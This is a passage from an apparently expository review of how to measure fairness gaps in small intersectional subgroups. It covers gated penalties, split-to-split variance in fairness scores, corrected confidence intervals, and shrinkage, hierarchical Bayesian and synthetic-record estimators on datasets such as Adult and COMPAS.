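The 228 groups in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* have an average of about 298 training records, including about 74 high earners. The paper gives these averages as 19.9 and 4.9 because it divides the 4,522 people among the groups as if each person belonged to only one. Each person actually belongs to 15 groups; a 30-year-old white woman born in the US, for example, is in "women", "white women", "white women aged 25 to 45" and so on. Many groups are still tiny, and in one set of runs only 156 of the 228 had at least two high earners, the minimum for calculating an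 equal opportunity gap.

Log loss measures how well a model's probabilities match the true labels. Lower is better, and a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% scores 0.693. The table shows each method's best log loss when its average significant excess was at most half that of an unconstrained model. COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants, and German Credit is about loan applicants. The squared-gap penalty treats every measured gap as real, and FAIRRET is a set of ready-made fairness penalties.

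| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.625 | 0.535 |
| Squared-gap penalty | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.536 |
| FAIRRET, version 1 | 0.427 | 0.656 | 0.541 |
| FAIRRET, version 2 | 0.462 | 0.637 | 0.541 |

SAFER also did best on two larger datasets. On Adult, three older methods never halved the excess, and the differences between methods are far larger than the random variation over 100 splits. But the comparison favours SAFER, because significant excess is what SAFER is trained to reduce. The other methods also target gaps that this measure counts as zero, so closing those gaps does not improve their scores.

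It is also unclear whether the gate is what helped SAFER on Adult. Besides using a gate, SAFER computes its penalty from values very close to the final yes-or-no predictions, while the methods in the table use raw probabilities. Switching SAFER to raw probabilities raised its log loss on Adult from 0.43 to 0.57 at a very low level of excess. Removing the gate instead made no difference until the penalty became strong. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that the gate's expected advantage on Adult did not appear. The Adult result is therefore better evidence about how to write a fairness penalty than about how to handle small groups.

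The gate mattered most on German Credit, which has only 1,000 people. With half of them used for training and 32 groups, an unconstrained model averaged less than one statistically significant gap, so a fairness penalty had almost nothing to correct. SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53 until λ reached 20. Without the gate, it rose to 0.60 at λ = 5 and to 0.69 at λ = 20. A log loss of 0.69 is what a model would get by giving every applicant a 50% probability of good credit. It is worse than the 0.61 from giving everyone 70%, the actual share of applicants with good credit.

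This failure is striking, but it depends on the setting. Without the gate, the same λ applies much more pressure, so a careful user would choose a lower one. The squared-gap penalty in the table also has no gate, yet with a well-chosen setting it came within 0.001 of SAFER on German Credit, a difference smaller than the standard error. The gate's benefit is that it protects against a badly chosen setting, which is useful because the right setting is hard to identify with so few records.

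*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that, because of this protection, SAFER largely leaves a small group's real gap uncorrected when the data can't prove it. In a simulation with a true gap of 0.15, the gap was significant in 9% of cases when the group had about five high-label records, in about half with 30, and in 95% with 120. With a gap of that size, SAFER would therefore usually give a group with five such records almost no help.

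Raising the significance level would protect more small groups, but the model would also react to more noise. The recommendation is to publish the raw gaps, intervals and group sizes with the score, and to treat an unproven gap as unresolved. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the features the model uses or how the organisation makes decisions. This approach seems right to me only if someone looks for that evidence, since a score of zero is easy to read as a pass.

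### Adding a subgroup's records back

Himmelreich and colleagues grew subgroups instead of shrinking them, to test whether their fairness scores improve when people collect more data. They trained ensembles of decision trees on each of 18 public datasets and identified each dataset's "critical" subgroups, those that determine the lowest accuracy, the optimist's score or the pessimist's score. They then retrained the models with 10% of a critical subgroup, 20%, and so on up to 100%, while keeping everyone else.

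Accuracy and both scores tended to rise as more members of the subgroup were added back. The rise was not perfectly steady, and the curves were most erratic for subgroups with only one or two members. Himmelreich and colleagues had expected that the optimist's score might discourage data collection, but they conclude that even this score did not do so on these datasets.

A rise in the optimist's score is stronger evidence that the model has improved than a rise in the pessimist's score, because group size enters both formulas directly. In Adult, the pessimist's score of 0.69 comes from the ten men in the race category "Other". With only five of them and the same accuracy, the score would be 0.62, so adding the other five raises it even though the model is no better. At the same accuracy, more data lowers the optimist's score by narrowing the interval, so when that score rises, accuracy must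 have improved by enough to outweigh the narrowing.

The accuracy figures are doubtful. Himmelreich and colleagues could not tell from the software which records each model had trained on, so they scored each model on all members of the subgroup. With three-fold cross-validation, each model had trained on about two thirds of them. A high score may partly reflect memorization, and it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new people. The researchers acknowledge this and say that they aimed to study the scores, not to measure true accuracy.

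The subgroups also vary widely in size. At the 10% setting, only one of the ten men in Adult remains, while Adult's critical subgroup for accuracy, white men in their fifties, shrinks from 4,256 members to just over 400. The collection also includes Communities and Crime, under the name us_crime, but with only one yes-or-no attribute, whether more than 6% of residents are Black. Its critical subgroup has 970 communities. An average trend across groups of such different sizes is weak evidence about the small ones.

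In an appendix, Himmelreich and colleagues test their objection that size weighting discourages data collection. They took subgroups with at most 10% of the data and multiplied each one's accuracy gap by its share of the data. When they removed a subgroup's records and gradually added them back, this weighted gap rose for every small subgroup in Adult and in a bank marketing dataset. In the two other datasets they show, a health survey and the Titanic passenger list, it rose at least initially for nearly all small subgroups. When they instead shrank and regrew the whole dataset, the weighted gap hardly changed in Adult and tended to fall in the other three.

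The results are consistent with the objection, but the arithmetic almost guaranteed them. Using all of a small subgroup's records instead of 10% of them raises its share of the data nine- or tenfold. The weighted gap will rise unless the extra records shrink the accuracy gap by at least the same factor, and hardly any model improves that much. The experiment is still useful because it confirms that the problem occurs in real models, and the whole-dataset version shows that the problem disappears when every group grows in proportion.

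### Separating a worse model from a noisier test

An experiment can separate the two effects of shrinking a subgroup if it divides the data *before* deleting anyone. The researcher can then thin the subgroup in the training set, in the test set, in both or in neither:

| | Full subgroup in the test set | Thinned subgroup in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full subgroup in training | Baseline | Same model, noisier evaluation |
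| Thinned subgroup in training | Worse model, same evaluation | Both effects, as in SparseAdult |

Comparing the two rows in the left column shows how much worse the model performs with fewer examples, and comparing the two columns in the top row shows how much the score varies when the model stays the same. Each thinning must be repeated many times with different randomly chosen people, because a single draw of 30 may be unusual.

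Adult's subgroup of 964 people is large enough for this kind of experiment. A researcher could hold out 482 of them for testing and train on the other 482, then on 60, then on 30. With 482 test records, the margin of error on a positive prediction rate of 0.20 is about ±0.04. With the 12 test records that SparseAdult leaves for the same subgroup, it is about ±0.23.

SparseAdult would be easy to improve. Kim and colleagues discarded 2,402 people from the thinned subgroups and used none of them in training. Scoring the finished models on these people would give margins of between ±0.03 and ±0.06, with little extra work. It would also show whether DRAF treats the thinned subgroups any better than its rivals do, which is unclear from the published scores.

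The Adult experiment with SAFER is a partial example, because it trains on a tenth of the data and tests on the rest. A subgroup as rare as Adult's smallest would have about 18 people in the training set and 160 in the test set. But the main comparison has no matching run with more training data, so it can't show how much the shrinking worsened the results.

The closest existing example is a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*. It creates groups in which an unconstrained model should find 70% of the positive cases, compared with 85% in a large reference group. The true gap is 0.15 for all of these groups, and only their size varies. The table shows the average gap on training and test data for the smallest groups (about six positive training records each) and the largest (about 204). Both penalised models have a log loss of about 0.46, compared with 0.36 without a penalty.

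| Groups | Training method | Gap on training data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No penalty | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| Smallest | Squared-gap penalty | 0.095 | 0.163 |
| Smallest | SAFER | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Largest | No penalty | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Largest | Squared-gap penalty | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| Largest | SAFER | 0.036 | 0.068 |

In the largest groups, the squared-gap penalty cut the training gap by 0.046 and the test gap by 0.039, so about 85% of the improvement carried over to the test data. In the smallest groups, it cut the training gap by 0.090 but the test gap by only 0.037, so about 41% carried over. Both this result and Kim and colleagues' breakdown suggest that fairness on a few training records often fails to carry over, but this result is better evidence because the true gap is known and the training gap clearly shrank.

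SAFER did better in the smallest groups, where about 72% of the improvement carried over, even though the gate is supposed to leave such groups alone. This is probably because all the disadvantaged groups in the simulation have the same problem. The model does not take group membership as an input, so a change that helps the largest groups also helps the smallest. A small group with a different problem would not benefit. The advantage over other methods is also tentative, because at similar log loss the differences in significant excess were not statistically significant over ten runs.

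Even this simulation shrinks the test groups along with the training groups. The smallest test groups have only five to eight positive records each, so noise would turn a true gap of 0.15 into an average measured gap of about 0.19. If a penalty removed the true gap, the measured gap would still average about 0.11. Because the data are simulated, thousands of extra test records could be generated for each group, which would remove nearly all of this noise.

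With real data, only a fairly large subgroup can provide both a thinned training set and a precise test. Adult's smallest subgroup could spare perhaps 96 people for testing, which gives a margin of ±0.08. Researchers therefore have to thin larger subgroups and assume that these behave like naturally small ones. Thirty people drawn at random from 964 are still typical of a group that the survey reached fairly well. If the survey mostly missed a group, however, the 30 people it did reach may be quite unlike the rest, and random thinning can't reproduce that difference.

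## Studies that repeat the train–test split

Dividing the same records differently between training and test sets can change a fairness score. Kim and colleagues seem to have encountered this on the full Adult dataset. REG, the baseline that penalises only marginal gaps, had a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than GerryFair and DRAF on the test data, although all three were nearly equal on the training data. They attribute REG's lead to "a training-test data discrepancy", which describes the result but doesn't explain it.

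### What could cause the discrepancy

The simplest explanation is sampling error in the test set. The three methods give different predictions for some people, and the test set may by chance contain more of the people for whom REG's predictions look fair. If two models disagree on 5% of people, the difference between their size-weighted gaps for a subgroup with a quarter of the data has a margin of error of about ±0.002 in a test set of 9,768 people. A lead of 0.001 or 0.002 could therefore easily be due to chance.

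Another possibility is that GerryFair and DRAF fitted noise in the training set. REG penalises only four gaps on Adult, one for each attribute. GerryFair penalises the worst of 16 subgroups, and DRAF covers up to 46 groups at the cut-off used for Adult. A penalty that covers more groups is more likely to respond to a gap that exists only in the training records. If this happened, GerryFair and DRAF would lose more of their fairness than REG on new data. The effect is probably small here, because the reported scores mostly reflect large groups, which have thousands of training records each.

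The training and test sets are random draws from the same 48,842 people, so they differ only by chance, and a difference in populations cannot explain a discrepancy between them. It could if someone trained on 1994 data and tested on data from a later year.

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) criticises random splits partly for this similarity. If the training data contain a bias from past decisions that will not recur, a random test set contains it too, so the score applies to the past. The paper proposes choosing a different test set with propensity scores, which estimate how likely a person with given features is to belong to a group. The score then applies to a different population. Such a change can't explain REG's lead, because all three methods used ordinary random splits.

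A researcher could distinguish sampling error from overfitting by training each method on many training sets and scoring every model on the same large test set. If REG still led on average, the other methods would be less fair on test data than on training data. If the lead changed direction whenever the test set changed, sampling error would be the better explanation.

### What five splits can settle

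Kim and colleagues average their results over five random splits, which guards against one unusual test set. A method that wins by a wide margin on this average has probably not won by luck alone, but a method with a slight lead might have.

Even if REG had been fairer than DRAF in all five splits, counting wins couldn't have shown a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the splits were independent and each method were equally likely to win each one, one of them would win all five 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time. The size of each win is more informative, but an average over the splits doesn't show it.

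Five results also give a poor estimate of how much the results vary. If they were independent and roughly followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. But the five test sets are not independent, because two random fifths of Adult share about a fifth of their members.

Choosing which version of a model to keep adds more variation. Kim and colleagues trained each model for up to 200 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Two versions can be almost equally accurate but differ in fairness, so a small change in the validation set could lead to keeping a version with a different fairness gap. The results from the five splits include this variation, but their average doesn't show how large it was.

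The published result is therefore good evidence that the three methods are close on Adult, and weak evidence about their order.

### An audit over 20 splits

Ferrara and colleagues studied how the verdict on each subgroup changes between splits. They made 20 random splits of Adult and of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing. On each split they trained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with fixed settings and no fairness constraint. They audited every group defined by race, age, sex or any combination of the three, which gives 88 non-empty groups in Adult and 81 in COMPAS.

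They compared two rules. A common one flags a group if its positive prediction rate differs from everyone else's by more than 0.1, whatever the group's size. Their own rule flags a group if a 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. If there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group, the rule calculates the interval from the ordinary standard error. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which in effect adds one to each of these four counts, draws many plausible sets of rates and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

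The table shows how the rules differ for three Adult groups for which Ferrara and colleagues report intervals. The measured gaps are the midpoints of the ordinary intervals.

| Group | People in the test set | Measured gap | Interval their rule uses | Flagged at 0.1 | Flagged by their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.115 | −0.176 to 0.176 | Yes | No |
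| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.153 | −0.174 to −0.115 | Yes | Yes |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.114 | −0.130 to −0.097 | Yes | Yes |

The first gap implies that one of the 12 men got a positive prediction. If two had, the gap would have been 0.03 and the model would have passed the fixed threshold. Even if a model gave positive predictions to such men and to everyone else at the same 20% rate, the 0.1 threshold would flag a group of 12 in 48% of test sets, so the rule is nearly uninformative for a group that small.

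In the COMPAS results, for example, the threshold flagged a violation for one small group in roughly half of the 20 splits, while the size-adaptive rule flagged none. For a larger group, the threshold was again inconsistent, but the size-adaptive rule flagged a violation in every split. The table's third row shows how this can happen. The gap for Black people in Adult is clearly not zero, but it is close enough to 0.1 that another split could put it on the other side.

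The two rules also disagreed consistently about some groups. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded 0.1 but the interval was too wide to exclude zero. In one large Adult group, the gap stayed below 0.1 but was statistically significant. Which rule is more suitable in the second case depends on the purpose of the audit, since a gap can be real but too small to matter much.

Ferrara and colleagues also show an Adult group for which their own rule gave different results on different splits. This is expected because a significance test also has a threshold. For example, if the overall positive rate is 0.20 and a group of 100 has a true gap of about 0.065, the test would flag the group in roughly half of all fresh test sets. The size-adaptive rule moves the point where results become unstable to a gap of about two standard errors, but some group will usually be near that point.

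Consistency is also too easy to achieve in very small groups. A rule that never flags any group is perfectly consistent, and no significance test can flag a group below the minimum detectable size. Ferrara writes in his thesis that the violations standard metrics find in small intersectional groups are often "essentially noise". For a group of 12, the data can't support that description, because the interval from −0.176 to 0.176 is compatible with both no gap and a severe one.

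The choice between the two intervals made little difference for most of Adult. Over all groups and splits, the rule gave 1,097 violations with the cut-off at 30, or about 55 of the 88 groups per split. It gave 1,159 with the cut-off at one, which uses the ordinary interval almost everywhere. The 62 extra violations are less trustworthy because they depend on the normal approximation in groups with very few predictions of one kind.

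The rule tests every group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, so a perfectly fair model would still produce about four false alarms per split in Adult. That is far fewer than the 55 gaps flagged, so most of them are probably real. But they are parity gaps, so they partly reflect differences between groups in the share of people who earn over $50,000.

### Earlier evidence that results depend on the split

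Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) reported "surprising variability in fairness measures" between train–test splits before Ferrara and colleagues ran their audit. Friedler's group believed nobody had pointed this out before. Their paper, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared fairness methods on five datasets, using ten random splits with two thirds of the records for training. Every method used the same ten splits, so no method could score better just because its test sets were easier.

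The five datasets differ greatly in size. Adult had 30,162 people after incomplete rows were removed, so each test set had about 10,000. The smallest dataset, on firefighters' promotion exams, had 118 people, with about 39 in each test set. The same ten splits therefore give much less information about a fairness method on the firefighter dataset than on Adult. *FFB* (2023), a later benchmark of fairness methods, also warns that minor differences in how researchers prepare and split the data can change the results significantly.

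Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, measured the instability on German Credit, the dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They repeated this with 10,000 different divisions, and the fairness results varied more than the accuracy results did, as expected, since the equal opportunity gap depends on far fewer people than accuracy does.

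They also developed a way to judge from a single evaluation whether one method is really better than another. It treats the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each group as uncertain, draws many plausible values for them, and calculates accuracy and fairness for each draw. This gives the probability that one method is better by more than 0.01 on both accuracy and fairness.

The Adult experiment used the training and test files that come with the dataset and compared men with women. A plain linear classifier and one with a fairness correction were equally accurate, at 0.805, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.05 for the plain classifier and 0.14 for the corrected one. The probability that the plain classifier was both fairer and more accurate was only 0.30, and the probability that it was fairer but less accurate was 0.69. It was therefore fairer with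 a probability of 0.99, and the main uncertainty was which classifier was more accurate.

Another comparison was less clear. The same plain classifier had a gap of 0.05 and a version with a fairness constraint had a gap of 0.01, but the probability that the constrained version was fairer was 84%. Both gaps are between all men and all women in a test set of 16,281 people. A difference of 0.04 between two methods would be much harder to establish on an intersectional subgroup.

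### Variation between training runs

A new split changes both the training set and the test set. To isolate the effect of changing the training set, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, kept the test set fixed and trained 101 models on resampled versions of the training set. They repeated this for ten splits.

For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about that person. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", then

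self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The value is 1 if all 101 models agree, about 0.7 if they split 82 to 19, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter of people it was close to 0.5, so their prediction depended almost entirely on the training sample. Predictions on Adult were more stable, with most people above 0.9, but they were less consistent for men than for women.

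Variation of this kind can make a small subgroup's score unreliable even if the test set never changes. Suppose a subgroup has ten high earners in the test set, and half of the models classify each of them correctly. If each model's errors on different people are independent, the subgroup's true positive rate will have a standard deviation of 0.16 across models. Real models usually agree more than this, at least on Adult, but people in rare subgroups may be the hardest to predict.

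Cooper and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by letting the models vote and making no prediction for people on whom the models disagreed too much. On most datasets, the differences in error rates between groups became small without any fairness training. They conclude that variance is undermining fairness experiments and that earlier work relying on a few models should be re-examined.

Adult was one of two exceptions. The average difference in false negative rates between men and women was 6.3 percentage points for single models and 4.1 for the voting ensemble, so random variation between models doesn't account for the whole gap. The ensemble's score leaves out everyone for whom it made no prediction. On Adult, the error rate for these people would have been close to 40%, compared with 8% for the rest.

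The conclusion that most datasets are "close-to-fair" also concerns comparisons between two large groups, such as men and women, and can't be extended to intersectional subgroups. An organisation that deploys a single model can't rely on the average over 101 models either, because its customers will be affected by the gap in that one model.

The difference between variation in training and variation in the test sample is clearest in CivilComments, because *WILDS* provides a fixed split. Researchers who train a model on this split several times and report the spread in worst-group accuracy are measuring only variation in training. Marchenko and Somov instead kept one model and resampled the test comments.

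The total uncertainty combines the variation between training runs with the sampling error from the test set. If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, and a group of 400 test comments adds a standard error of 2.4 points, the total for one run is √(2² + 2.4²), or 3.1 points. Averaging over many runs removes the variation between runs but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same test comments.

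### Why resplitting understates the uncertainty

Random resplits use different test sets, but no number of them can remove test error, because every test set comes from the same dataset. If each test set is a fifth of the data, Adult has only enough people for five non-overlapping test sets, and further splits reuse the same people.

Barrainkua and colleagues draw on a result by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio that makes this precise. Suppose that K splits each give a score with variance v, and that any two of the scores have correlation r. Then

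variance of the average = v × ( r + (1 − r)/K )

The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first doesn't. Researchers who divide the standard deviation between splits by √K, as they would for independent results, leave out the first term altogether. Their interval is too narrow by a factor of

√( 1 + Kr/(1 − r) )

If a model's prediction for each person did not depend on the training set, the correlation would equal the fraction of the data used for testing, because two random test sets have that fraction of their members in common. The table applies this to the designs above.

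| Study | Test share | Splits | An ordinary interval would be too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Adult | 20% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, Communities and Crime | 40% | 5 | 2.1 |
| Friedler and colleagues | 33% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 33% | 20 | 3.3 |

More splits make the error worse, since the ordinary interval keeps shrinking while the true uncertainty barely changes. For example, Adult's smallest subgroup has 38 people in each 20% test set. Suppose its true rate of positive predictions is 0.20. After 20 splits, the ordinary margin for the average rate would be ±0.025, while the correct margin would be ±0.062. After 100 splits, the ordinary margin would be ±0.011 and the correct one ±0.058. More splits cannot bring the correct margin below ±0.057, because the subgroup has only 192 people in total.

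The overlap also makes the spread between splits smaller than the spread between new test sets. In the audit by Ferrara and colleagues, accuracy on Adult had a standard deviation of 0.0021 over the 20 splits. New test sets of the same size would give about 0.0026, and the formula predicts 0.0022 for overlapping ones. The observed value is below 0.0026, as expected, but 20 splits are too few to confirm a difference this small.

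Models usually vary with the training set, which lowers the correlation between results from different splits due to shared test records. But the training sets overlap too. Two random training sets that each contain 60% of the data share, on average, 60% of their records, so their models are more alike than models trained on separate samples would be. In tenfold cross-validation, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets share eight ninths of their records.

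Barrainkua and colleagues allow for this in cross-validation by dividing the number of records by 1 + (K − 1)r, where K is the number of parts and r is the correlation. This is the same correction as for clustered records. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 applicants in German Credit count as about 526. The published version, *Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024), estimates the correlation separately for each group and method, since some are more sensitive than others to the training data.

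They checked the 2023 version by counting how often repeated cross-validations of German Credit fell inside their 95% region. With the usual value for the correlation, the region contained nearly all the results for most methods but only 90% to 94% for methods that adjust predictions after training. Using a value specific to each method raised this to at least 99%. This is evidence that the conclusions no longer depend much on the split. It can't show that a new sample of 1,000 applicants would give a result inside the region, because every repetition used the same applicants.

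A more cautious method, also from Nadeau and Bengio, divides the dataset into two halves and runs the entire procedure separately in each. Half the squared difference between the two results estimates the variance, and averaging over several divisions makes the estimate steadier. The method overstates the variance for the full dataset because each run uses only half the data, but it doesn't treat reused records as new data. Each half would contain about 96 people from Adult's smallest subgroup.

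In Communities and Crime, at least 456 subgroups have only one community, which can't be divided between training and test data. With 40% test sets, each of these communities is in the test data for two splits out of five on average, and about 35 of the 456 would not be in the test data for any of five random splits. Running a thousand splits would show precisely how models tend to classify each of these communities, but almost nothing about how they would classify another community like it.

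## Trials of better estimators for small subgroups

If a dataset has only five records from a subgroup, resplitting it adds no information about that subgroup. A better estimate has to draw on other records, usually from subgroups that share some of the same attributes. For example, a model's results for women overall and for Black people overall are some guide to its results for Black women. Several teams have tested methods that do this, though none of the trials below used CivilComments or Communities and Crime.

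### Pulling a small group towards the average

Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 2 of the 5 people in a subgroup and to 20% of people overall. The subgroup's measured rate is 0.40, but five people are so few that the difference could easily be chance. A shrinkage estimate is a compromise between the two rates. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive a version called empirical Bayes:

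estimate = overall rate + w × (measured rate − overall rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the measured rate, about 0.20 × 0.80 / 5 = 0.032, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups. If τ is 0.10, then w = 0.01 / 0.042 = 0.24 and the estimate is 0.20 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.25. Adding 16 imaginary people with a positive rate of 20% to the subgroup gives the same estimate, (2 + 3.2) / (5 + 16) = 0.25. Shrinkage hardly affects large subgroups. A subgroup with 200 positives out of 500 would have a w of 0.97 and an estimate of 0.39.

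τ is unknown, so researchers estimate it by subtracting the expected sampling noise from the variance of the measured rates, much as Lum and colleagues do in their correction. The older James–Stein estimator uses one value of w for every subgroup, so it pulls the rates of a group of 5 and a group of 5,000 by the same fraction.

The table shows how accurate the estimate for a subgroup of five people would be on average, with τ set to 0.10. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

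| True rate in the subgroup | Average shrunk estimate | Typical error of the measured rate | Typical error of the shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

In the middle row, shrinkage reduces the typical error even though the subgroup's true rate is twice the overall rate. But it also reduces a true gap of 0.20 to an average estimated gap of 0.05. Shrinkage therefore works well for estimating rates accurately across many subgroups, but poorly for finding the one subgroup that a model treats differently.

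### Bayesian models on Adult

Foulds and colleagues wanted better estimates of two fairness scores, the largest size-weighted gap and a measure called differential fairness. The latter compares the rate of each outcome y between every pair of subgroups s and t:

ε = the largest value of | log( P(y | s) / P(y | t) ) |

Under a common legal rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of discrimination. The 80% threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22. If nobody in a small subgroup gets a positive prediction, ε is infinite.

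Smoothing is a simple repair that adds a constant α to the count of each outcome. It prevents infinite scores but uses no data from other subgroups. With α = 1, the rate for a subgroup with 2 positives out of 5 changes from 0.40 to 3/7, or 0.43. This is further from the overall rate of 0.20, because smoothing moves every subgroup's rate towards one half.

The model that Foulds and colleagues recommend, hierarchical logistic regression, does borrow:

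log-odds of a positive outcome in s = constant + effects of each attribute value of s + deviation of s

The deviations follow a bell curve whose width the model learns from the data. If a subgroup has few records, its deviation stays near zero, and its estimate depends mostly on the effects of being a woman, being Black and so on. The deviation can grow to fit the data when the subgroup has many records.

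They tested this and several other models on Adult, with 16 subgroups defined by race, gender and whether a person is from the US. They merged Native Americans with "other", which removed the smallest subgroups, for which they thought their methods would probably have helped more. In one test, they compared the models' estimates with the rates of positive predictions in held-out data. The best model beat the raw training rates by 2.5% on a standard measure of fit, and by 11% when it had only a tenth of the training data.

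A harsher test used 1% of the data. The table shows the average error in ε, using the fully Bayesian version of each model.

| Model | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothing | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.614 | 2.083 |
| Logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |

The hierarchical model cut the error on Adult by 84%. The remaining error of 0.341 is still larger than the legal threshold of 0.22, so a 1% sample of Adult is not enough to tell whether a classifier meets the 80% rule. Borrowing information across subgroups can also increase the error. On COMPAS, naive Bayes had nearly four times the error of the raw rates.

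The "true" ε in this test was the median of all the models' estimates on full-size resampled datasets, so it was itself partly based on borrowing information across subgroups. If most of the models smoothed away a real peculiarity of a small subgroup, the test would not count that as an error.

Foulds and colleagues also ran a simulation with known true rates and the same subgroup sizes as in the Adult test set. The hierarchical model and an average of all the models came closest overall. But the researchers deliberately made the subgroups' rates correlated, which is when borrowing information across subgroups works best. Smoothing gave a good single estimate of ε for the simulated Adult data, but its range of plausible values did not include the true value. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer confidence intervals to Bayesian models because they think intervals are better suited to statistical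 and ethical analysis.

### Structured regression on hospital data

The trial by Herlihy and colleagues had a better reference for checking its estimates. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated 73,988 other admissions as the full population. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate the model's scores on the full population for 32 subgroups defined by race, age and gender. Eight of the subgroups had fewer than ten records in the sample, and nearly half had fewer than 25. One sample had six Hispanic women over 80, while the population had about 90.

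Their method, structured regression, fits an equation to the measured scores:

score of s = constant + effects of its attribute values + effects of explanatory factors + effect of s itself

The explanatory factors are subgroup averages, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. The fit minimises the sum of the squared errors, weighted towards larger subgroups, and λ times the total size of the effects. The method returns the measured scores unchanged if λ is zero, and gives every subgroup the same score if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation.

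To calculate the weights, they estimated one variance from all the subgroups and divided it by each subgroup's size. This avoids standard errors of zero in tiny subgroups. It also improved the ordinary confidence intervals, which contained the true value too rarely when the variance was estimated separately for each subgroup.

Across 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein all had much lower errors than the measured scores, especially in subgroups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for small subgroups and empirical Bayes for large ones, but the differences were slight. So the simple formula at the start of this section gives most of the benefit.

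The main advantage of structured regression is its confidence intervals. Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to build intervals for the other two estimators. The structured regression intervals were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. However, the researchers averaged this success rate over all subgroups, so the intervals could fail often for one unusual subgroup without much effect on the average.

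Narrowing the interval by 20% is also a modest gain. Collecting about 56% more records would narrow an ordinary interval by the same amount, so for a subgroup of six, structured regression helps about as much as adding three or four people.

### Synthetic test records

Another approach is to generate synthetic records for each subgroup. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the test set and scored the classifier on the records it produced. The generator can learn how features and labels are related across the whole test set and apply that to subgroups with few records, although it adds no new information about those subgroups.

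On Adult, they trained the classifier on 8,400 people, gave the generator a test set of 2,100, and measured the classifier's true score on another 19,600. They repeated this with ten random test sets. For small racial groups, the synthetic records gave scores closer to the truth than the real test records did. For combinations of two features, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with synthetic records and 20.3 with real ones.

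This comparison left out combinations with fewer than 100 records, so it doesn't cover the smallest subgroups. The error for real records is also puzzlingly high. If the cut-off applies to the 19,600 people, a combination that just meets it would have about 11 people in the test set, and the sampling error in its accuracy would average at most about 12 points.

In a separate comparison of generators on racial groups, with fixed training settings, the best generator's accuracy estimates were off by about 1 point for each of the two smallest groups but by 17.6 points for a group with 9% of the records. That group had about 190 real people in the test set, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 2 points on average, so the synthetic records gave a far worse estimate than the real ones they came from.

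Generating more records would not have fixed this, because even a million synthetic people would only bring the ordinary standard error close to zero without correcting the generator's mistakes. Van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generators and base the interval on how much their scores differ. Over five datasets, these intervals contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals. But they can miss an error that all the generators share, and the 17.6-point error varied by only about 0.3 points.

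When they reduced subgroups to fewer than ten test records, the intervals spanned 0.1 to 0.2. They advise collecting more data in such cases.

Researchers also rebalance training data with synthetic or repeated records to give small groups more influence on the model. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, warn against doing this without considering the ethics. Some methods determine during training whose records to overvalue or undervalue. Generated faces of underrepresented groups can resemble blackface, even if they improve the model. Wang and colleagues see no equally clear objection to synthetic rows in a table.

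Using rebalanced data in an evaluation can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Copying five people's records 20 times gives 100 rows, and a calculation that treats these rows as independent would give a margin of error of ±0.08 for a rate of 0.20. The real margin is still about ±0.35, because the data still cover only five people.

### Auditing many subgroups at once

An auditor can also accept that estimates for small subgroups are uncertain and focus on avoiding false conclusions from them. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that bounds the gaps of all subgroups, with a 95% chance that every bound is correct.

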